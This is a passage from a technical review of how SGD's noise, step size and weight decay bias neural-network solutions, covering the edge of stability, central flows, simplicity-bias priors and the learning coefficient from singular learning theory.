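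Another route to low rank depends on weight decay. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank at most one, so a minibatch gradient has rank at most $B$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the old weights by $1-2\eta\lambda$ at each step, which makes them fade. After many steps, the layer is close to a sum of recent gradients. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, conclude that, if the norm of the layer's weights settles down, the layer scaled to unit norm ends within $\epsilon$ of a matrix of rank at most

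$$\frac{B\log(2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

This bound holds for any data and any width, but it is usually too large to be informative. For $B = 128$, $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is about 6.8 million. It does correctly predict whether changing each hyperparameter raises or lowers the rank. When Galanti and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR10, smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank, and without weight decay the bias toward low rank disappeared. The lower rank had only a marginal effect on generalisation.

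In some settings, noise hardly changes what a network learns. Corlouer and colleagues studied deep linear networks with small initial weights, which learn the singular values of their target from largest to smallest. Assuming balanced layers aligned with the target, they found that SGD learns them in the same order as gradient flow, but more slowly. Without label noise, each singular value ends where gradient flow would take it. With label noise, it settles into an approximately Boltzmann distribution, presumably because the noise varies little near the learned value.

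Vyas and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks and transformers on new data in every batch. When they switched from high noise to low noise during training, the networks converged to the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout. This is evidence against a lasting effect of noise in single-pass training, which may have too few steps for slow drift along a surface of solutions to matter.

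## Large step sizes and training at the stability limit

The modified loss and the stochastic differential equations assume steps that are small relative to the curvature of the loss, but neural networks often train with steps about as large as the curvature allows.

On a quadratic loss $\frac12hx^2$ with curvature $h > 0$, gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta h$ at each step. It converges only if this factor is between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $h < 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. At $h = 19$ the factor is $-0.9$ and training converges, while at $h = 21$ it is $-1.1$, so $x$ changes sign and $|x|$ grows by 10% at each step. With several weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpness $S$, its largest eigenvalue, must be below $2/\eta$. The regression on one data point has sharpness 5, which is why training diverged above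 $\eta = 0.4$.

A network's sharpness changes as its weights move. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that in full-batch training the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches the stability limit, $2/\eta$. The paper calls this rise progressive sharpening. The sharpness then hovers around the limit while the loss continues to fall, with many temporary increases.

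*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run of a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with $\eta = 0.01$. The sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce along the top eigenvector by larger and larger amounts, and the loss rose. But training didn't diverge, because the sharpness suddenly fell below 200 and the bouncing died down. The sharpness then rose again and the cycle repeated. There is a good explanation for why the sharpness falls, but why it rises remains unexplained.

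### How bouncing lowers the sharpness

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies a loss with two weights that behaves this way. In its simplest form it is

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12 y x^2 - \varepsilon(x+y),$$

with a small $\varepsilon$. The loss has a valley near $x = 0$ that slopes gently down toward larger $y$, and the curvature across the valley is $y$ itself. Moving down the valley therefore increases the sharpness. Gradient descent gives

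$$x \to (1-\eta y)\,x + \eta\varepsilon, \qquad y \to y + \eta\left(\varepsilon - \tfrac12x^2\right).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $y$ rises by 0.001 per step while $x$ is close to zero. Once $y$ passes 20, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows. When its size exceeds $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$, the bracket in the second update becomes negative and $y$ falls. Once $y$ drops below 20, $x$ shrinks, and $y$ then starts to rise again. Small cycles take about 440 steps. Berthier also includes a term in $x^3$, which makes the cycles die down if it is large enough.

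Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) found the same mechanism in the third derivative of a general loss, as Cohen and colleagues recount. Suppose the weights are displaced by $x$ from a point $\bar w$ along the top eigenvector $u$. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S(\bar w)\,u + \tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

The middle term changes sign with $x$ and produces the bouncing. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so its effect accumulates. Each gradient step on the loss therefore includes a step of size $\frac12\eta x^2$ down the gradient of the sharpness. This feedback is called self-stabilisation. Label noise reduces the trace of the Hessian through the same term in the expansion, but with the weights displaced by noise rather than by instability.

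In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) restate Damian, Nichani and Lee's theorem that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to a path that follows the loss gradient but is projected back into the region $S \le 2/\eta$ after every step. The theorem assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit, but in the vision transformer run, a second eigenvalue reached that limit at about step 3,600.

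### The central flow

With several eigenvalues at the limit, the bouncing is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues avoid following it in detail by averaging over it. If $x$ has average zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the middle term of the expansion disappears and the averaged weights follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right],$$

where one unit of time is one step. To find $\sigma^2$, they use the observation that sharpness doesn't settle above the limit. Under this equation it changes at the rate

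$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \eta\,\langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle - \tfrac12\eta\sigma^2\,\|\nabla S\|^2 .$$

If gradient flow would push the sharpness past $2/\eta$, the two terms must cancel, so

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

In the two-weight example, this gives $\sigma^2 = 2\varepsilon = 0.02$, the value of $x^2$ at which $y$ stops rising. Substituting $\sigma^2$ into the equation removes the component of $\nabla L$ along $\nabla S$. The central flow therefore follows gradient flow within the region $S \le 2/\eta$ and moves along the region's boundary whenever gradient flow would leave it.

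With several eigenvalues at the limit, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $\sigma^2$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\nabla_w\langle H(w), \Sigma\rangle\right].$$

Here $\langle H, \Sigma\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the gradient treats $\Sigma$ as a constant. The bouncing must stay within the span of the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is $2/\eta$. $\Sigma$ must have no negative eigenvalues and must keep the eigenvalues at $2/\eta$ from rising further. Cohen and colleagues find $\Sigma$ at each moment by solving a convex optimisation problem based on these conditions. If no eigenvalue is at the limit, $\Sigma$ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

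A larger step size $\eta$ moves the weights faster and shrinks the region they can move in. The loss along the central flow never rises. The measured training loss is higher than this by about $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/\eta$ on average, because the actual weights are on the walls of the valley rather than its floor.

### How accurate it is, and what kind of formula

Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on six architectures. They trained a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer on a subset of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model on sorting sequences. They trained each architecture separately with the square loss and with cross-entropy. They derived central flows for gradient descent, for RMSProp, which scales each weight's step using a running estimate of its gradient size, and for a version of RMSProp that uses one scale for all weights.

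The actual weights generally stayed close to the central flow, and much closer to it than to the corresponding flow without the curvature term. The central flow also predicted the networks' outputs and the smoothed loss curves. When three eigenvalues of the vision transformer were at the limit, it accurately predicted the variance of the bouncing in each of the three directions. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss improved slightly on gradient flow below the limit but failed at the limit.

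The central flow became less accurate as the step size grew, and large spikes in training could also make it inaccurate. It was often less accurate for cross-entropy than for the square loss. Gradually replacing a smooth activation with a ReLU also reduced its accuracy, which matters because many of the exact results on implicit bias concern ReLU networks.

The closed form that the central flow offers is a differential equation, which has to be solved numerically. Solving it requires the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and the gradients of their eigenvalues along the path, and this much computation kept the experiments small. The central flow is still more informative than a restatement of the training procedure, because the constraint $S(w) \le 2/\eta$ is known before training and the details of the oscillations don't affect the long-term path. But the constraint alone doesn't select a solution,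 since the endpoint also depends on where gradient flow would go and when it meets the boundary.

For RMSProp, one limiting case comes closer to an explicit penalty. Cohen and colleagues argue that with a large $\eta$ and a short memory for past gradients, the averaged path approximately follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\hat P(w)^{-1}\,\nabla\!\left[L(w) + \frac{\eta^2}{4}\operatorname{tr}\hat P(w)\right],$$

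where $\hat P$ is the diagonal matrix with the smallest trace for which $2\hat P - H$ has no negative eigenvalues. If $H$ happens to be diagonal with positive entries, the extra term is $\frac{\eta^2}{8}\operatorname{tr}H$. Unlike the small-step correction for gradient descent, it can differ between exact fits. In general one still has to solve an optimisation problem to evaluate it at each $w$.

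### A derivation from a sharp valley

The averaging argument is heuristic, and letting $\eta$ go to zero cannot make it exact, because the sharpness would then never reach $2/\eta$. Berthier instead keeps $\eta$ fixed and writes the loss as $g + \varepsilon h$. The function $g$ is at its minimum everywhere along a valley and determines the curvature across it, while $\varepsilon h$ adds a gentle slope along it. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the motion separates into three timescales. The bouncing changes direction at every step, the cycles in sharpness take on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps.

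Expanding gradient descent in powers of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ gives the central flow as the leading term, which is gradient flow on $h$ along the valley, confined to the part where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. The expansion also defines $\sigma^2$ precisely as the average squared displacement over one cycle. The next term describes the cycles and explains why they persist when several eigenvalues are at the limit. Holding all those eigenvalues in place usually requires a covariance of rank two or more, but at any moment the weights bounce along a single direction, so that direction has to keep changing to produce the required covariance on average.

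Berthier presents these results as conjectures with strong support, since the method matches terms of the expansion but doesn't prove that the remainder is small. It assumes that the valley is straight, that the loss curves upward in every direction across it, and that the rescaled path has a limit that never leaves the stable region. The last assumption can fail. Without the term $-\varepsilon x$ in the two-weight example, $x$ becomes so small before the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$ that the bouncing takes a long time to build up again. Meanwhile, the sharpness rises far past $2/\eta$, and in Berthier's simulation the run eventually diverges. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs a small disturbance across the valley, which noise or even rounding error could provide.

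Other models average only over the bouncing and keep the cycles. *Rod Flow* follows the midpoint and separation of consecutive iterates, and *Edge Flow* (2026) describes the size of the bouncing with a separate differential equation. In a test on a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow both tracked gradient descent well, though they were closer to each other than to the actual weights. According to Berthier, the cycles these models predict often have the wrong size or timing, so the models are only slightly more accurate than the central flow.

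Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both rod flow and the central flow from an explicit function of two points,

$$A(w,w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w'\|^2 .$$

The stationary points of $A$ are the points where gradient descent stops, with $w = w'$, and the pairs of points between which it alternates forever. In the two-weight example, one such pair has $y$ near 20 and $x$ near $\pm0.14$. The same approach gives central flows for momentum and Adam. $A$ has a closed form, but it does not determine which stationary point a run will reach.

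### What stability implies about the learned function

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) translates a limit on sharpness, which constrains the weights, into a condition on the function the network computes, for networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units. The paper studies which exact fits are stable, meaning that SGD stays nearby on average after reaching them. A fit with sharpness above $2/\eta$ is unstable at any batch size, because the average SGD step equals the full-batch step.

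At an exact fit of the square loss, the Hessian is the average of $\nabla_wf(x_j;w)\,\nabla_wf(x_j;w)^\top$ over the training examples. Many settings of the weights give the same function $f$, with different sharpness. Mulayoff and colleagues proved that for all of them

$$S \ge 1 + 2\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx .$$

The 1 comes from the output bias, which changes every prediction equally. Combining this with $S \le 2/\eta$ gives

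$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \le \frac1\eta - \frac12 .$$

The weight $g(x)$ is the smaller of two expressions, one for the training inputs on each side of $x$. If $X$ is a randomly chosen training input, the expression for the right-hand side is

$$P(X>x)^2\;\mathbb E[X-x \mid X>x]\;\sqrt{1+\mathbb E[X \mid X>x]^2},$$

and the other is its mirror image. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the integral is just the sum of its changes in slope, each multiplied by $g$ at the point where the function bends.

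For training inputs at $-1$, $0$ and $1$, the weight is $g(x) = \frac{\sqrt2}{9}(1-|x|)$ between $-1$ and $1$ and zero outside. With step size $\eta = 1$, the bound is 0.5, so a function with a single bend at $x = 0.1$ can change slope there by at most 3.5. The limit rises to about 32 for a bend at $x = 0.9$, and there is no limit outside the range of the data. With $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is 9.5, which allows bends 19 times as sharp. Above $\eta = 2$, no exact fit is stable.

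In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the step size when gradient descent was close to an exact fit. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother fit. Unlike Jin and Montúfar's curvature penalty for very wide networks, the bound doesn't depend on the initialization. But the stability condition only excludes functions and doesn't rank the ones that satisfy it. The bound also assumes that no bend coincides with a training input, and the version without this assumption has an extra term that is small only when the network has few surplus units.

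### Minibatches

The 2021 edge-of-stability paper limits its precise claim to full-batch training. With minibatches the sharpness settles below $2/\eta$, and smaller batches lower it further. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity settles at $2/\eta$ instead. They call it Batch Sharpness:

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[\nabla L_{\mathcal B}^\top H_{\mathcal B}\,\nabla L_{\mathcal B}\big]}{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla L_{\mathcal B}\|^2},$$

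where $L_{\mathcal B}$ is the loss on a random minibatch and $H_{\mathcal B}$ is its Hessian. It measures how strongly each minibatch's own loss curves along the step that the minibatch causes. In their image-classification experiments, it rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there across a range of step sizes, batch sizes and architectures.

A Batch Sharpness of $2/\eta$ doesn't by itself prove instability. SGD with a fixed step size always jitters, and Andreyev and Beneventano show that any steady jitter brings a similar ratio to about $2/\eta$, even on a quadratic with low curvature. They therefore changed the step size or batch size during training. The loss spiked only when they did this after Batch Sharpness had reached $2/\eta$, which is better evidence that this value marks a real limit. The limit depends on the Hessians of individual minibatches. The usual stochastic differential equation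 contains only the covariance of their gradients, so it can fail to reproduce the limit even if its noise has the right strength.

Liao and colleagues explain why the ordinary sharpness ends up lower. Let $x$ be the displacement along the top eigenvector, as before, and let $\zeta$ be the gradient noise in that direction, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. Close to the limit,

$$x \to -\big(1 + \eta\,(S - 2/\eta)\big)\,x - \eta\zeta .$$

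Noise keeps adding to the average of $x^2$, so to keep it constant the factor in front of $x$ must shrink it, which requires $S < 2/\eta$. The average of $x^2$ is still $2\alpha/\beta$, as in full-batch training, where $\alpha = \langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle$ measures progressive sharpening and $\beta$ is the squared length of $\nabla S$ perpendicular to $u$. Balancing the two effects gives

$$S \approx \frac2\eta - \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}.$$

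Since $\sigma_u^2$ is inversely proportional to the batch size, the gap should be too. Liao and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with $\eta = 0.01$. The sharpness settled at about 208 in full-batch training and 191 with batches of 50. The corresponding values for a convolutional network were 202 and 131. For the fully connected network, the gap scaled as the batch size to the power $-1.27$, while the predicted exponent was $-1$. They mainly tested how the gap scales, because its predicted size is sensitive to how one measures $\alpha$.

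The derivation assumes that one eigenvalue is at the limit, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly constant, and that $x^2$ is almost uncorrelated with the sharpness. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are measured during the run, so the formula explains the level at which the sharpness settles but can't predict it before training. It also doesn't give the path of the weights. Cohen and colleagues leave extending central flows to minibatches as an open problem, and they are not sure that SGD oscillates around any deterministic path. They suggest that a differential equation might still predict SGD's loss curve or the network's outputs, even if none can predict the weights.

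## Formulas borrowed from Bayesian inference

For most networks, nobody can write down the long-run distribution of SGD, but Bayesian inference provides a candidate that can be written down for any network. It is the distribution of solutions we would get by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. Several researchers have proposed that SGD reaches each solution with roughly the same frequency as this random sampling. Its inductive bias would then be a conditional probability, and the step size, minibatches and path of training would matter little.

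The proposal is exactly right for ordinary linear regression. Take the single data point $x = (1,2)$, $y = 5$. Conditioning standard normal weights on $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ gives the same distribution that gradient descent produces when it starts from standard normal weights, because gradient descent never moves the weights along the line of exact fits. Training a nonlinear network generally does move the weights in directions that the data leave undetermined, so this argument doesn't apply there.

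### The prior and posterior over functions

An architecture defines a map from parameters to functions, which sends each setting of the weights $w$ to the function $f_w$ that the network then computes. Drawing $w$ at random, usually from the distribution used for initialisation, gives the prior over functions:

$$P(f) = \text{the probability that } f_w = f .$$

In classification one can identify a function with the labels it gives to a finite set of inputs, so there are finitely many functions to count. Suppose the training set $S$ has no noise. Bayes' rule then gives every function that fits $S$ the posterior probability

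$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}, \qquad P(S) = \sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g),$$

and every other function gets zero. If three functions fit, with priors of 0.02, 0.004 and 0.001, their posteriors are 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04. The data eliminate functions but leave the relative odds of the survivors unchanged, so all of the bias comes from the prior.

The total prior mass $P(S)$ also limits the error on new inputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use a PAC-Bayes theorem, a standard type of guarantee in learning theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets of $m$ examples, a function drawn from the posterior has an expected error $\epsilon$ that satisfies

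$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1} .$$

With $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expected error is at most 9.6% even if random weights fit the whole training set with probability only $e^{-1000}$, which is far too small to find a fit by chance. If every binary labeling is equally likely under the prior, $P(S) = 2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound rises to 50%, the same as guessing.

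Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(S)$ by approximating random networks with Gaussian processes, and the resulting bounds followed the true errors of trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 fairly closely. The theorem applies to SGD only under an extra assumption, which they call informal, that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the weights that give zero training error.

### The bound from Kolmogorov complexity

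Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior for a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. They sampled up to $10^{10}$ random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies fit Zipf's law, with the $r$-th most common function having a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$. The most common function should therefore appear about once in 89 samples, whereas under a uniform prior any given function would almost certainly never appear.

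They explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory, which Dingle and colleagues had derived for input-output maps in general:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b} .$$

$K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. The idea behind the bound is that one can describe common functions briefly. Given the sampling procedure, one can list all the functions with their probabilities and assign short labels to the common ones, so that $f$ needs a label of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. The label plus a description of the procedure is a program for $f$, and hence

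$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + \text{constant}.$$

Rearranging this gives the bound with $a = 1$. The constant is small compared with $K(f)$ only if the map is simple to describe. A network's architecture takes few bits to specify, however many weights it has.

No algorithm can compute $K$ for every function, so in practice researchers use a proxy. For the Boolean network, Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how well a standard compression method can shorten the string of 128 outputs. They also try the length of the shortest Boolean expression for the function and two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. For image classifiers they use the critical sample ratio, an estimate of how densely the decision boundaries lie around the data. The proxies correlate with each other and with the measured probabilities, but they don't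 agree exactly, so the choice of proxy affects which functions count as simple. The bound also contains two constants that have to be set for each map.

A more basic objection is that the bound could hold and still explain very little. It is only an upper limit, so a simple function can be rare. It also holds for a uniform prior, because every function then has probability $2^{-128}$ and none has a complexity much above 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove that a map is biased. It implies only that any very common functions must be simple. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, points to deep networks with tanh-like activations and large random weights, for which the simplicity bias starts to disappear. Their prior approaches a uniform one, and the bound becomes loose for simple functions.

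### What measured priors add

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this exception experimentally in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used ten-layer tanh networks on the same Boolean problem and varied $\sigma_w$, which sets the standard deviation of the random weights. Raising it from 1 to 8 weakens the simplicity bias without changing the architecture.

The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly like $2^K$, so a bias toward individual simple functions doesn't guarantee that a typical draw is simple. If $P(f)$ is proportional to $2^{-\alpha K(f)}$, the probability of drawing some function of complexity $K$ is proportional to $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. At $\alpha = 1$, the growth in the number of functions cancels the bias, and all levels of complexity are equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a complexity of 120 is about a thousand times as likely as a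 complexity of 20.

At $\sigma_w = 1$, Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity. At $\sigma_w = 8$, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, yet almost all the functions drawn were complex. When they trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, the $\sigma_w = 8$ network did much worse on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly among all the functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

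At least for small networks, this answers the objection that the bound is too loose to matter, because the measured prior is biased almost as strongly as the bound allows. But it doesn't establish that SGD samples from the posterior, because changing $\sigma_w$ changes both the prior and SGD's starting point, and in diagonal networks the starting scale affects the solution for reasons unrelated to random sampling.

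A second test, in which they predicted the results of training from the prior, bears more directly on SGD. If a function is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon(f)$ of all inputs, it fits $m$ random training examples with probability $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$. Averaging over training sets gives approximately

$$\langle P(f \mid S)\rangle_m \propto P(f)\,\big(1-\epsilon(f)\big)^m .$$

With $m = 64$, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has its prior probability multiplied by about 0.001. There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. They multiplied the measured probability of each complexity level by the average of $(1-\epsilon)^m$ over the five most accurate functions they found at that level.

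They compared the prediction with the functions that a variant of SGD found in 1,000 runs, recorded when the training error first reached zero. The prediction reproduced the main trends for both values of $\sigma_w$, three targets and several training-set sizes. This is good evidence that the prior largely determines how complex the learned functions are. However, two learning procedures can produce functions of the same complexity but differ in which of those functions they produce most often.

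Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the posterior this way for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with depth, as would be expected from a weaker simplicity bias. They limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all. SGD may add useful biases, particularly by learning features, and they expect these to help explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

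### The learning coefficient

The counting approach works when functions assign labels to a finite set of inputs. When outputs are real numbers, the weights that fit exactly usually have zero volume, so the relevant quantity is the volume close to them. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models with many equivalent parameter settings, describes this volume with a single exponent.

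Let $L(w)$ now be the expected loss on new data, measured as a negative log-likelihood, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and the whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, is often 1. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define $\lambda$ in this way around any local minimum, whereas Watanabe's original version covers the whole parameter space. When $m = 1$, halving an already small tolerance takes $\lambda$ additional bits of precision in the weights.

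For the loss $w^2$, the weights with loss below $\epsilon$ satisfy $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $w^4$ they satisfy $|w| < \epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. With $n$ examples, we can distinguish losses that differ by about $1/n$, so 10,000 examples determine $w$ to within about 0.01 for $w^2$ and 0.1 for $w^4$.

A loss that is quadratic in all $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, so a network with a million weights can have a $\lambda$ much smaller than 500,000. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, an example from Lau and colleagues, $\lambda$ is only 1/4 at the origin.

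The learning coefficient does not measure sharpness. The losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both have $\lambda = 1/2$, and their difference in curvature affects only $c$. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing its function, but Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of variables.

### Trading loss against complexity

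The Bayesian posterior over weights is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ times the prior density, where $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples. The posterior probability of a region is therefore proportional to the integral of this product over it. Near $w^*$, most of the integral comes from weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum. These have a volume of order $n^{-\lambda}$, so the integral is roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm, the free energy, is

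$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n,$$

with $L$ short for $L_n(w^*)$. The posterior favours the region with the lower free energy.

If two solutions have equal losses, only $\lambda$ matters. A difference of 5 in $\lambda$ gives the simpler one odds of $n^5$, which is $10^{20}$ at $n = 10{,}000$. If the losses differ, the preference can reverse as data accumulate. Suppose solution B has a loss lower than A's by 0.001 but a $\lambda$ higher by 5:

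| Examples $n$ | B's advantage in loss, $0.001n$ | B's cost in complexity, $5\log n$ | Approximate posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 46.1 | $4\times10^{15}$ to 1 for A |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | even |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | $3\times10^{18}$ to 1 for B |

The posterior thus puts more weight on the simpler, less accurate A until there are about 54,500 examples. This crossover is approximate because the formula omits smaller terms such as $\log c$. If A's region has ten times the volume constant of B's, the crossover comes about 2,500 examples later.

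Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give the general condition in *You Are What You Eat*. The simpler solution is preferred while $n/\log n$ is less than the difference in $\lambda$ divided by the difference in loss. They see this as a problem for AI alignment, since a simple solution that departs from the designers' intention could be preferred over a more complex one that follows it, even when the intended solution has the lowest loss.

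A small $\lambda$ is also associated with good predictions. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the expected excess loss of Bayesian predictions on new data is about $\lambda/n$, so a solution with $\lambda = 50$ has an expected excess loss of about 0.005 at $n = 10{,}000$.

### Does SGD follow the posterior?

The free-energy formula is a theorem about the Bayesian posterior for large $n$. It requires technical conditions, including that the loss is analytic (a power series describes it near every point), which ReLU networks generally violate. Applying the formula to SGD requires assuming that SGD tends to reach the regions the posterior favours. The posterior depends on the number of examples but not on training time, so many applications also assume that more training steps act like more data.

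Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, shows how noise could produce a preference for low $\lambda$. Larsson studies gradient flow with added noise of equal strength in all directions, in the limit of small learning rates. A special case of one of the paper's examples is the loss $V = x_1^4x_2^2$, which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, $\lambda$ is 1/2 on the line $x_2 = 0$ and 1/4 on the line $x_1 = 0$.

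Suppose the weights start on the line $x_2 = 0$. Noise makes $x_2$ fluctuate, and the fluctuations settle at a level where $V$ divided by the learning rate averages 1/2, whatever the value of $x_1$. The slope of the loss in $x_1$ is $4V/x_1$, so the average pull on $x_1$ is $-2/x_1$. This pull grows without limit as $x_1$ approaches zero, and the weights end up and stay on the other line, where the valley is wider and random motion has more room.

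Larsson derives a similar motion toward lower $\lambda$ for any analytic loss but doesn't prove that the noisy process converges to this motion. The method doesn't cover noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian, such as label noise. It also uses the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theory uses the expected loss, and Larsson leaves open how the two are connected.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material. The weights spread more slowly than in ordinary Brownian motion because low-loss regions are hard to move through. In a region where the effective diffusion coefficient $D$ is constant, they obtain the steady state

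$$p(w) \propto e^{-\gamma L(w)/D},$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $L$ is again the training loss. Apart from the prior, this is the Bayesian posterior with $\gamma/D$ in place of $n$. They conclude that SGD differs from the posterior mainly because it can't reach some regions in a reasonable time.

The derivation assumes large batches and noise that a single number can describe, although real minibatch noise varies in strength and direction. In the model, $D$ depends on $\lambda$, so the formula holds only where $\lambda$ is roughly constant. It therefore compares weights within one region and doesn't show that SGD makes the trade-off between loss and $\lambda$ across regions that the free-energy formula describes.

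### Estimating the coefficient during training

For a real network, one can't calculate $\lambda$ from its definition. Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting the weights wander around the trained solution $w^*$ and measuring how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

They sample $w$ from a density proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)/\log n}$, with an extra term that keeps $w$ close to $w^*$. Without that term, the loss rises on average by $\frac{\log n}{2n}$ when it is $w^2$ and by $\frac{\log n}{4n}$ when it is $w^4$, so the formula gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

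In ResNet18 runs on CIFAR10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of $\lambda$ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs. This supports a link between $\lambda$ and generalisation. It also counts against simply equating SGD with the posterior, because the posterior for a given network and training set doesn't depend on learning rate, batch size or momentum, and so can't account for the differences between these runs. A posterior with an adjustable temperature might account for them if one could derive the temperature from the training settings.

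Other experiments track $\lambda$ during training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$ and then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one, as the posterior would when $n$ increases. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, fell in steps while the estimated $\lambda$ rose in steps. The paper describes the connection between the theory and SGD as conjectural.

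These results fit the Bayesian account but could also have other explanations. Matrix factorisation trained from a small initialisation also moves from simple to more complex solutions, because its components grow at different rates. That explanation involves neither noise nor a posterior.

Changes in the opposite direction are harder to explain with the free-energy formula alone. In grokking, a network's test accuracy improves abruptly long after it has fit the training set. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats this as a choice between basins of the loss. Since the dataset doesn't grow during training, the posterior gives the most weight to the same basin throughout. The formula can identify that basin, but it doesn't explain why SGD finds another one first or predict how long SGD will stay there.

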